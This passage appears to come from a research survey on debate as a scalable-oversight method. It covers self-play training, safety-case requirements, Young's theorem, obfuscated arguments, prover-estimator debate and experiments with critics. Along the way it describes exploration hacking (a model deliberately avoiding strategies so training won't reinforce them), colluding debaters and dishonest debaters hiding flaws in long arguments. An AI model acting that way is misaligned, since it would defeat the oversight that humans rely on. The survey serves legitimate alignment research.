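The count is one too high for every range that contains 91 and correct for all the others. The critic can't see this, because the counts all match its own. But conceding would earn it nothing, so it picks a part anyway. If it chooses at random, in proportion to how many numbers each part contains, the debate is equally likely to end on any of the 100 numbers. One debate in 100 ends on 91, and the judge finds that 91 is divisible by 7. In the other 99, the proposer's final claim is true and the proposer wins.

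Over 300 training debates, the critic has a 95% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Each win makes the six choices that led to 91 a little more likely, and these small increases multiply. A critic that makes each choice with probability 0.6 reaches 91 in about one debate in 21, while one that makes each with probability 0.9 reaches it in more than half of its debates.

By then the proposer usually loses when it answers 26. It could reach 25 by leaving out a different number, such as 89, but the critic could then win by challenging either 89 or 91. The proposer is safe only if it stops counting 91, so the reward favours the true answer.

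The judge discovers the fact by division. Neither copy knew it, and the debate only determined which number the judge would test. Until the critic's first win, its choices work no better than random picks by the judge, and worse than picks from the 26 numbers that the proposer calls prime. Debate does better later, once the critic has learned which numbers the judge should test.

If every debate covers the numbers from 1 to 100, the critic could also memorise the route to 91 without learning that 91 is not prime, and still answer "yes" when asked whether it is prime. Training on many different ranges makes this less likely, because the routes then differ and only the number stays the same. Short ranges also speed up the search, since a critic choosing at random between 90 and 99 reaches 91 in one debate out of ten on average.

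### Whether training finds the winning critique

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the main benefit of debate emerged through self-play training, so it matters which errors such training can find. A critic can find one false prime among 100 numbers by luck, but among a million numbers, random guessing finds it only about once in a million debates. Even a faint hint greatly improves these odds. Narrowing a million numbers to one takes about twenty choices between halves, and a critic that picks the right half 60% of the time finds the error about once in 27,000 debates. At 70%, it finds the error about once in 1,250. Training can therefore expose an error that the copies partly recognise much more easily than one they don't recognise at all.

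Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, in this case an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent. Their argument requires three things of training:

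- A pair of models close to a global equilibrium exists and needs only realistic amounts of computing.
- Training has settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater.
- That local equilibrium is close to a global one, where no change of any size would help much.

Two copies that both count a false prime could meet the second requirement but fail the third. If the critic almost never reaches the false prime, small changes in its behaviour bring almost no extra reward, and the proposer has no reason to change either. Training then looks finished, even though a critic that went straight to the error would always win.

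Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence that training avoids getting stuck like this. They worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A blind spot has the same effect without any intent. Their sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Nobody yet knows how to provide robust guarantees. One idea is to draw many samples from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does. Another is to keep the proposer fixed, train the critic further, and watch whether the proposer's reward falls. Either check would probably expose the mistake about 91, which takes a few hundred attempts to find, but probably not one false prime among a million numbers if the critic had no hint where to look.

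Even a complete version of Buhl and colleagues' argument would only limit the share of wrong answers, so a blind spot that affects few questions could remain. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge will respond. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts and never see the correct answers. They define a "debate learning dimension" for each set of judges the debaters might face. It is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters would make in the worst case. If it is infinite, no such pair can guarantee any fixed limit on its mistakes.

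One of their examples supports the case for opposed roles. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and the proposer has two possible arguments. One makes the judge give the right answer whatever the critic replies, while the other, weaker argument makes the judge adopt the critic's reply. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only when it loses. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument never loses, so it never changes. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all rounds end in a mistake. If the critic always contradicts the proposer, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. That critic doesn't know the right answer either, and corrects the proposer only by disagreeing.

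The example also shows that the critic's objective must be chosen carefully. If researchers rate critics by their worst-case losses, the agreeable critic scores as well as the contrary one, because both lose every round against a proposer with a decisive argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure regret, which leaves out the rounds that no critic could have won. By that measure, only the contrary critic does as well as possible.

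In another example, however, debaters with opposed goals can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. On one question, the judge's verdict always reveals the right answer, whatever the debaters argue, but the opposed proposer still guesses afresh each time. Its strategy counts as optimal because it only has to be good in the worst case, and other questions could force the proposer to lose half its rounds anyway. A proposer trained on rewards would presumably notice that one answer always wins, so the example is better evidence about worst-case regret as a goal than about training with opposed roles.

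Lechner and colleagues suggest that researchers explore training with cooperating debaters. The cooperating debaters in their theorem want to make as few mistakes as possible, but training can't reward that directly when nobody knows the right answers. It can only reward verdicts, and two debaters rewarded for the same verdict could collude, a possibility Irving and colleagues wanted to rule out.

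### When the judge cannot check the last step

In the debate about 91, training works because the judge can test the last number. Suppose instead that the judge can't test whether a number is prime. If it relies on memory and also remembers 91 as prime, the critic loses at 91 as it does at every other number. The critic never earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. If the judge tosses a coin, the critic wins half the time at every number, so choosing 91 earns no more reward on average than any other choice. In both cases the copies keep counting 26 primes, however many debates they have.

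A judge who can multiply but can't find factors is an intermediate case. The critic has to both reach 91 and offer a factorisation. For a number below 100, it needs to try only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors, so a critic that picks one of them at random and works out the other factor correctly would win about once in 400 debates instead of once in 100. Correction is slower but still possible, because the judge can verify that 7 × 13 is 91.

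Many questions have no last step of this kind. Buhl and colleagues point out that people may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that a researcher's taste or a research plan may be hard to defend step by step. A debate about whether a research direction is promising might never narrow to a claim that the judge can check.

Occasional errors by the judge need not prevent the correction. Suppose the judge can do the division but gets it wrong 2% of the time, at random. A critic that steers at random then wins about 3% of its debates, and two-thirds of those wins come from the judge's errors. But steering to 91 wins 98% of the time, compared with 2% for any other number, so with enough training the reward still favours 91. Buhl and colleagues also expect random errors to cancel out over training, but worry about systematic ones.

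A few wrong verdicts can do much more damage in some debates than in others. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which the best debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms. Debate is more fragile because, as in the prime-counting debate, only certain verdicts reveal the error. There, only the verdicts at 91 do. If the judge gets the first three of those wrong, a critic steering at random waits an average of 400 debates for its first useful win, instead of 100.

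Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument would change the mind of a judge who already believes the proposer's false opening statement. Their suggestions included a majority vote of several judges. A vote helps when the judges make different mistakes, but not when most of them share the false belief.

A judge's false belief can even teach the copies a new mistake. If the judge thinks that 91 is prime and 97 isn't, the critic wins whenever it steers the debate to 97. The proposer learns to leave out 97 and keep 91, so its total falls to 25, the correct number of primes, but it is now wrong about two numbers instead of one.

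## The argument that copies with the same knowledge cannot correct each other

In the debate about 91, the judge supplied the missing fact by dividing by 7. Without that check, the two copies could learn only from each other, and each already knows what the other knows. Young (2026) states this objection as a theorem in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*. The paper compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses a model's verdict on an answer as the reward. It concludes that debate between identical copies can do no better than one model that criticises itself.

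### Young's theorem

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with many dimensions. Young places every possible answer in such a space. In this theory, a model's knowledge is the part of the space it can reach, called a subspace, which its training data determines. In ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, a flat sheet through the centre is a two-dimensional subspace. A model confined to that sheet could give any answer on it, but none above or below it.

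Young compares two models by the angles between their subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until every dimension is paired. The models know exactly the same things if all the angles are zero, and share no knowledge if all are 90 degrees.

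A vector w of length 1 represents the ideal answer under some written set of principles, and an answer's score is how far it extends along w. The best score a model can achieve alone is the length of w's projection onto the model's subspace, which is like the shadow w casts on it. That score is 1 if the ideal answer lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to the subspace.

Young then assumes that debate lets two models combine everything they know. Let K be the better model's best score alone. The other model may add directions that the first one lacks, and η, its private information, is the length of w's projection onto those added directions. They are perpendicular to the first model's subspace, so by Pythagoras's theorem the best combined score is √(K² + η²). The advantage of debate is the improvement over K:

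Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.8, this gives:

| Private information η | Best score with debate | Advantage Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.806 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

A small amount of private information gives very little advantage. When η is small compared with K, the advantage is about η²/2K, so halving η cuts the advantage to a quarter. When η is much larger than K, the advantage is close to η.

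Two identical copies have the same subspace, so neither adds a direction the other lacks, and both η and Δ are zero. Adding more copies would not change this. Irving and colleagues had welcomed shared weights as an easy way to match the debaters' abilities, but Young argues that this choice removes the advantage of debate entirely.

Young also concludes that debate loses its value gradually as models become more alike, and uses this to explain why Goel and colleagues found that similar models oversee each other less well. The formula doesn't imply a gradual loss without a further assumption. Suppose the first model knows a single direction, and w has a component of length 0.8 along it and 0.6 perpendicular to it. If the second model's direction lies in the same plane but one degree further from w, the two directions together span the plane, so η is 0.6 and debate gains 0.2. If the two directions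 are identical, debate gains nothing. Young gets a gradual decline by assuming that w leans equally towards each model's version of every paired direction. The result for identical copies doesn't need that assumption, but the sudden jump suggests that the theory overstates how easily two debaters can combine slightly different knowledge.

### When rivalry stops models from pooling knowledge

Even if two models do have different knowledge, competition can stop them from combining it. Young shows this with a game in which each debater either contributes its knowledge to a joint answer or holds back and argues for its own position. Suppose the joint answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.8 if both hold back and 0.5 if only one contributes. Each debater's reward is this score, plus a bonus λ if it held back.

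With a bonus of 0.1, both debaters contribute. The debater that moves first gets 1 by contributing and only 0.9 by holding back. With a bonus of 0.3, the second debater would still contribute if the first one did, since 1 is more than 0.8. But the first debater gets 1.1 by holding back, so it holds back, the second does the same, and the answer scores 0.8. The threshold for the bonus is 0.2, the difference in score between the best joint answer and the safe one.

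This game is not zero-sum, because both debaters benefit from a better joint answer. In a zero-sum debate, they have no common interest to weigh against the bonus. The result also matters less for self-play than for debate between different models, since identical copies have the same knowledge and so nothing to pool.

### What the theorem leaves out

Young's theorem shows that RLAIF and debate have the same best achievable result when the debaters have the same knowledge. Both methods reach the right answer if it lies inside the model's subspace, even if the model started out preferring a wrong one, and neither reaches it otherwise. The theorem therefore doesn't show that copies keep their shared errors.

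Both methods reach that ceiling because the judge in the theory scores every answer perfectly. Such a judge would prefer 25 to 26 as the number of primes up to 100 without a debate, and a single model could learn the right count from its scores. But researchers proposed debate for judges who can't score answers this way. In the prime-counting example, debate replaces a total the judge can't check with a single number it can check, which helps even when η is zero.

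Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect, but considers this irrelevant when the debaters share all their knowledge, because debate and RLAIF would reach the same result. That would follow if the judge's mistakes affected both methods equally. They don't in the prime-counting example, because the judge assesses the total under RLAIF and a single number under debate.

Experiments confirm that debate can make a judge more or less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. The researchers accounted for what judges believed beforehand, so that they would not mistake existing knowledge for a benefit of debate. Human judges became more accurate, especially the less confident ones. Results for weaker language models ranged from significant improvements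 to declines, with no comparable gain in most settings. These experiments did not test whether the debaters shared an error, but they show that the perfect-judge assumption leaves out both a main benefit of debate and a main risk.

The assumption of a linear score matters less. Young notes that real principles involve thresholds and combinations of criteria that no single direction can represent. This undermines the exact formula, but not its result that debate between identical copies has zero benefit. If two models can produce exactly the same answers, pooling their answers adds no new ones, however the judge scores them.

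The theory also assumes optimal play, so Δ compares the best that each method could achieve. Real training usually falls short of that. If both methods could reach 0.8, but RLAIF reaches 0.6 and debate reaches 0.7, debate has helped even though Δ is zero. If debate is harder to learn, it could instead do worse than RLAIF. Young calls the gap between theoretical and realised advantage interesting in its own right, and the theorem can't predict its size.

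In the theory, debate helps only by pooling knowledge, so the theory leaves out flaws that are easier to detect than to avoid. GPT-4 needed only a reason to check its false divisor of 9677 in order to reject it, not another model's knowledge. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. A copy may therefore be able to find mistakes that it would have made itself, though such mistakes also become harder to find as models improve.

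Finally, the theory leaves out what the copies can learn from the judge's verdicts. Young lets a model pick up new directions during a debate, but only from its opponent, so the two models' combined knowledge never grows and two copies have nothing to learn from each other. In the debate about 91, the new fact came from the judge's verdicts.

The theorem still rules out the possibility that self-play debate works because the second copy knows something the first doesn't. Any advantage must come from better use of what the model already knows, from making the judge's task easier, or from information in the verdicts. The theorem also suggests that a fair experiment would compare two debating copies with one model that criticises itself using the same amount of computation. Comparing them with a single unchecked answer would make debate look better than it is.

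### How discussion can entrench a misconception

Identical copies gain nothing from each other in Young's theory, and in practice they might make each other more confident in a mistake. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) analysed discussions in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Many papers call this debate, but it has no judge or opposed rewards, and the models are free to agree.

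In their analysis, a model first infers an underlying concept θ from what it reads and then answers according to that concept. The probability of a new answer is proportional to

the sum over all concepts θ of P(answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(answer 1 | θ) × … × P(answer n | θ).

The first three factors determine how the model would answer alone. Each remaining factor comes from one of the n answers the model has just received, and gives more weight to the concepts that would make that answer likely.

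Suppose a model gives a misconception a 60% probability, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and each answer that expresses the misconception is three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Reading one such answer raises the model's odds to 4.5 to 1, and reading six raises them to more than 1,000 to 1. This treats the six answers as independent evidence, but if they came from copies of the same model, they largely repeat one belief.

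Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical models in a debate grows, the chance that another round changes the models' favourite concept falls to zero. They also prove that the group's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. The first result is about very large groups, while a debate between two copies has only two members. That result also applies whether the favourite concept is right or wrong, so copies that are usually right will usually settle on the truth.

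The researchers tested this pressure to conform by giving models eleven answers to read and varying how many of them agreed on a randomly chosen answer. The more answers agreed, the more likely a model was to repeat the chosen one. Even so, six copies of one model that discussed a question for ten rounds usually did better than the model alone:

| Model | Yes/no questions | School subjects | Common misconceptions | Arithmetic |
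|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% → 84% | 73% → 74% | 61% → 63% | 53% → 88% |
| Llama-3 | 76% → 78% | 67% → 70% | 53% → 55% | 25% → 33% |
| Llama-2 | 67% → 68% | 41% → 47% | 47% → 52% | 11% → 13% |
| Mistral | 80% → 82% | 66% → 65% | 48% → 51% | 13% → 19% |

By far the largest gain was in GPT-3.5's arithmetic, where mistakes often differ between runs and a model can check them. On common misconceptions, the gains were only two to five percentage points, with a margin of about three points on each figure. This pattern is consistent with discussion mainly removing mistakes that vary between runs, but the experiments didn't separate those from shared errors.

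Mixing two models did not help by itself. In all twelve combinations of model pair and benchmark, three copies of each model together did worse than six copies of the better one. This may be because the stronger model had weaker partners, so the result provides little evidence about mixing equally capable models.

Accuracy mostly rose further when Estornell and Liu removed answers that were too similar, kept those most relevant to the question, and had a language model list and correct the errors in each answer. GPT-3.5's score on questions about common misconceptions rose from 63% to 69%. Listing and correcting errors is close to what a critic does, but some of the three changes made results worse when applied alone, so the gain may not have come from looking for errors.

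Later work on the same kind of discussion suggests that the danger depends on how readily the models conform. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts a tipping point beyond which a group adopts a collective bias. The tipping point depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness in their answers.

A critic in a zero-sum debate gains nothing by agreeing with the proposer, so it has an incentive to disagree. This incentive changes what the critic argues, but it may not change what the critic believes after reading the proposer's answer. In the made-up example, reading one wrong answer raised the probability of the misconception from 60% to 82%. A critic that solves the question before reading the proposer's solution would avoid this increase, but it would still start with the same 60% probability of the misconception as the proposer.

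### Flaws that neither side can locate

A critic can also know that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A standard test can show, without finding any of its factors, that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, since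 an honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the flaw is so hard to find.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

A debater can defend a false conclusion by asserting that some statement A is true and that A implies the conclusion. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then split each assertion into two in a similar way, again leaving exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the argument's 1,024 steps is false, so checking one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

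The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be as long as dishonest ones. One honest physics argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater who trusts it and another who says it probably contains a flaw somewhere.

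Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. A reader summarised the finding in a comment below their post, writing that an expert can often defend a false claim with an argument that an equally able expert can't fault. Two copies of one model are in the same position. Reading the proposer's activations wouldn't help the critic either, since the proposer has no information about where the flaw is.

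In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they don't share an error about the answer. But if the proposer sincerely believes a false answer and defends it with a thousand-step argument, the one false step is just as hard to find, and a critic that believes the same answer has less reason to look for it.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

A protocol might still succeed when neither copy can locate a flaw, if it doesn't require the critic to locate it. In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), the proposer breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the critic only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The proposer then chooses which subclaim to break down next. It earns a reward when it correctly predicts that one of the critic's estimates is too high or too low, compared with the critic's next set of estimates or, in the last round,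 the judge's verdict. It also earns one at the start if the critic's estimate favours its answer.

Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The critic says that one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with its view that the main claim is false. If the proposer picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The proposer therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

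The same idea applies to shared errors. Suppose the judge can check each claim, and both copies believe every claim of a certain kind, but one in five of these claims is false. A critic that gives each claim a 100% chance of being true leaves the proposer with the full starting reward every time. A critic that gives each claim an 80% chance cuts this reward by a fifth on average. The proposer can't recover the loss by claiming that 80% is too low, because its gains on the true claims cancel its losses on the false ones. The critic benefits from the right amount of doubt even though it can't tell which claims are false. It needs to know how often such claims are false, which it could learn from past verdicts.

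According to the main theorem, a fully correct proposer that uses suitable arguments can guarantee itself a certain minimum reward. Against the right critic, a proposer that answers 80% of questions correctly earns on average at most 80% of that amount, plus a small margin. Developers could therefore use the proposer's average reward to check whether training has worked. If a blind spot remained, the reward would be too low, even though no debate had identified the false claims.

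In the proof, this critic can call the same functions as the proposer and is constructed by playing the proposer against itself many times. Two copies of one model fit this assumption well, so shared weights help here, whereas in Young's theory they remove the advantage of debate.

The proof shows only that a suitable critic exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on questions where those answers are unknown. Two copies that start with the same false confidence would have to learn the right level of doubt through training. Researchers have since begun to test whether reinforcement learning can teach this. If the critic stays overconfident, the proposer's reward stays high and the warning sign never appears. The size of the critic in the proof also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. One factor in its size is 2^(3q) for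 q subclaims, or about a billion for ten subclaims.

The honest proposer must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, a condition Irving lists alongside stability in a comment on the protocol. If both copies are wrong about a subclaim the argument needs, neither can play the honest proposer on that question.

### Why the arguments have to be stable

An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely its subclaims are. Under the current definition, an argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

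Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, a critic would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, before the majority disappeared. This gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of 99 steps has ρ = 99 if one false step breaks it.

The protocol needs stability only so that true claims can win. If an argument is unstable, a critic can still defeat it when it is false, but may also defeat it when it is true. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, so the researchers suggest checking mathematical steps by computer and using debate for less exact claims. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

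The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments by rejecting fragile arguments in general, whether honest or dishonest. Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarises the work. She praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem.

It is also uncertain how often stable arguments exist. The 2025 version obtained them by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but the paper acknowledges that the protocol can't verify this independence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author doesn't work on debate, tries to formalise the problem. Dependence between pieces of evidence is a concern for self-play because ten reasons one model gives for a claim may all rest on the same false belief.

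### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, drops the probability estimates. The proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic works out how many subclaims would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If that number is too small, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim until the judge can check a claim directly.

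Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when no more than 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority. The critic wins by pointing this out, even if the proposer is right.

A critic with the same blind spot as the proposer can therefore do its job perfectly. It only has to understand the argument's structure, pick a subclaim at random and accept the judge's verdict. It doesn't have to doubt the proposer's answer or recognise a false subclaim.

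If the top-level claim is false, the critic wins with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching the error at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 970,299 final claims, and checking them all would take far more work than running the debates.

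In the prime-counting debate, each count is right only if both of the smaller counts it is split into are right, so ρ is 2 at every split. A million numbers need about 20 splits, after which the guaranteed chance of catching one number wrongly counted as prime is no better than that of picking it at random. The protocol makes shared errors easy to catch only when a false conclusion requires many false subclaims.

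*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. To be right 95% of the time on an argument with ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 58 verdicts, even if the critic is honest and sees the whole argument. The paper leaves open whether another protocol could do better by using the critic's own ability to solve the problem. With such a protocol, a critic that partly recognises an error might find it sooner, but one with a blind spot has no such ability to use and would presumably still need a number of verdicts that grows with ρᵈ.

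## Experiments that set untrained copies against each other

How quickly debate training can expose a shared error depends partly on how well the model already recognises its own mistakes. Researchers can measure this in existing models without training them to debate. These experiments show which errors a copy already notices and can explain, but not what it might learn from thousands of rewarded debates, as in the reinforcement learning by Kenton and colleagues.

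### How often a critic endorses its own model's mistakes

Elasky and colleagues had one model write a solution and then, as critic, decide whether it was right. A weaker model, usually from the same family, was the judge. Three debater models wrote programs for 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Hidden tests and answer grids showed which solutions were right.

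The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions. The table gives the gain from debate in percentage points and critic error rates calculated from the published counts.

| Model in both roles | Task | Proposer right | Wrong solutions the critic endorsed | Right solutions the critic rejected | Judge's gain |
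|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 63% | 22% | 1% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 61% | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 74% | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 68% | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |

The critics caught between 47% and 78% of their own model's wrong solutions and endorsed the rest, so sharing weights did not prevent them from catching many of these mistakes. The puzzle figures are rough because Gemini and Opus each gave fewer than 50 wrong answers. The researchers also did not measure how often each model would repeat a given mistake, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes were chance errors from sampling.

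One success seems to involve a recognisable error. A programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program by Qwen3.5-122B ruled out only sums below n. The judge accepted the program when it saw no critique. When the critic pointed out the error, the judge tried three nodes with a target of three and found that the program built a tree with a sum of five.

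In a pilot debate on a mathematics problem, the same model failed to catch its mistake. The proposer concluded that 25 students needed 300 candies, the sum of the numbers from 0 to 24. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and called the derivation sound, but did not question how the proposer had interpreted the problem. The addition is correct, but 300 is not the official answer.

In 85–100% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong solution, the critic had accepted the proposer's rule or interpretation and checked the solution only against that. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers had not yet checked them against human reviewers' labels, so the percentages are uncertain. If they are roughly right, some endorsed mistakes may not be shared errors, because the critic might have solved the problem correctly if it had not started from the proposer's rule or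 interpretation.

### What the judge does with the critic's verdict

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. The judge therefore gained most of the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it also seems to have adopted the critic's mistakes. With Gemini, the critic endorsed a wrong solution on 8.3% of all puzzles, and the judge did the same after the debate.

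A critic that agrees with its copy's mistake can make the judge more likely to accept that mistake. The judge in the Opus pairing tended to reject solutions when it saw them without any argument. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the right solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. Much of the benefit of debate in this pairing came from the critic agreeing with right answers, which explains how debate could help so much even though the critic missed half of the mistakes.

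The gain shrank when the judge was as capable as the debaters. With Qwen3.5-122B in all three roles, debate improved the judge's score on code by 3.3 points instead of 14.0, and with a simpler prompt by only 1.9, which was not statistically significant. The score after debate hardly changed, and the gain shrank because the stronger judge was better at assessing a solution without a critic. This fits Young's argument that a copy has no knowledge to add, and suggests that much of the original gain came from the critic being a stronger model than the judge.

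The extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least on code. When two separate consultants each defended their own solution, the judge did no better than with a single consultant in the larger Qwen pairing, and did worse in the smaller pairing. Later exchanges between proposer and critic also added little. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement.

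Readers objected that this was closer to a grader with extra support than to adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The researchers accept that the game is not adversarial, and this limits what the study shows about zero-sum debate. But the critic's freedom to agree makes the results a better measure of what it notices. A critic that had to attack every solution would also have objected to the mistakes it endorsed here, and it would be harder to tell errors it had found from flaws it had invented.

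### Errors in the model's own response

A model may overlook an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because the error is in text it has just written. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models give themselves poor feedback when nobody supplies the right answers, but that result didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated them by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the error was part of the user's message. In the other it was part of the model's own response, which the model then had to continue. Fourteen open-weight models without extended reasoning answered questions that ranged from trivial sums to mathematics problems with several steps. Tsui measured the gap as

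1 − (share corrected in the model's own response) / (share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own response, the gap is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The gap averaged 64.5% across the models. Tsui calls this gap a "self-correction blind spot", but it is nearly the opposite of a blind spot as defined here, because the model recognises the error when it appears in a user's message.

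Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes this as a sign that the ability to self-correct is present but suppressed. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In common datasets for models without extended reasoning, the typical example contains no correction markers such as "wait" or "however". Data from reasoning models contains many, so the gap may be smaller in models that reason at length.

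These results are encouraging for debate, because the critic reads the proposer's solution as someone else's text. But Tsui inserted the errors in the main experiment, and most didn't come from the model being tested. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, even though the errors now appeared to come from the user. The rest may be blind spots, but this isn't confirmed because the models weren't told to look for flaws.

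The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues caught a far larger share of their own model's mistakes. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but those critics had instructions to check the solution and were generally more capable. A model that misses a mistake in conversation may therefore be able to find it when asked to look.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied the same problem in models that review their own code. A model wrote a patch for a software bug and rated how likely it was to be correct, and the patch's tests then showed whether it worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

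| Where the model rated its patch | Score |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Later in the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same response | 0.89 |

Ratings in the original conversation were less accurate, mainly because the model scored failing patches too highly. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code was not enough to produce the bias.

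The high score in a new conversation suggests that a fresh copy can recognise many faults that the original overlooks. The fresh copy was only giving a rating, so it needed no opponent to do this. A fair comparison between debate and self-criticism should therefore have the self-criticising model review its answer in a new conversation.

### Choosing among many critiques

A single critique shows only what a copy notices on one attempt. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment sampled many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge. This method, called best-of-N, approximates training with less compute. They applied it to the proposer and the critic separately, so they could test whether a stronger critic made the selected solutions more accurate.

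For each question, the debater model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge then gave the probability that a solution was right after reading it with one of its critiques. The proposer's selection favours solutions with a high score, and the critic's selection favours critiques that lower it. A made-up example with two solutions and three critiques of each shows how the two selections fit together:

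| Solution | Judge's score without a critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| B (right) | 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

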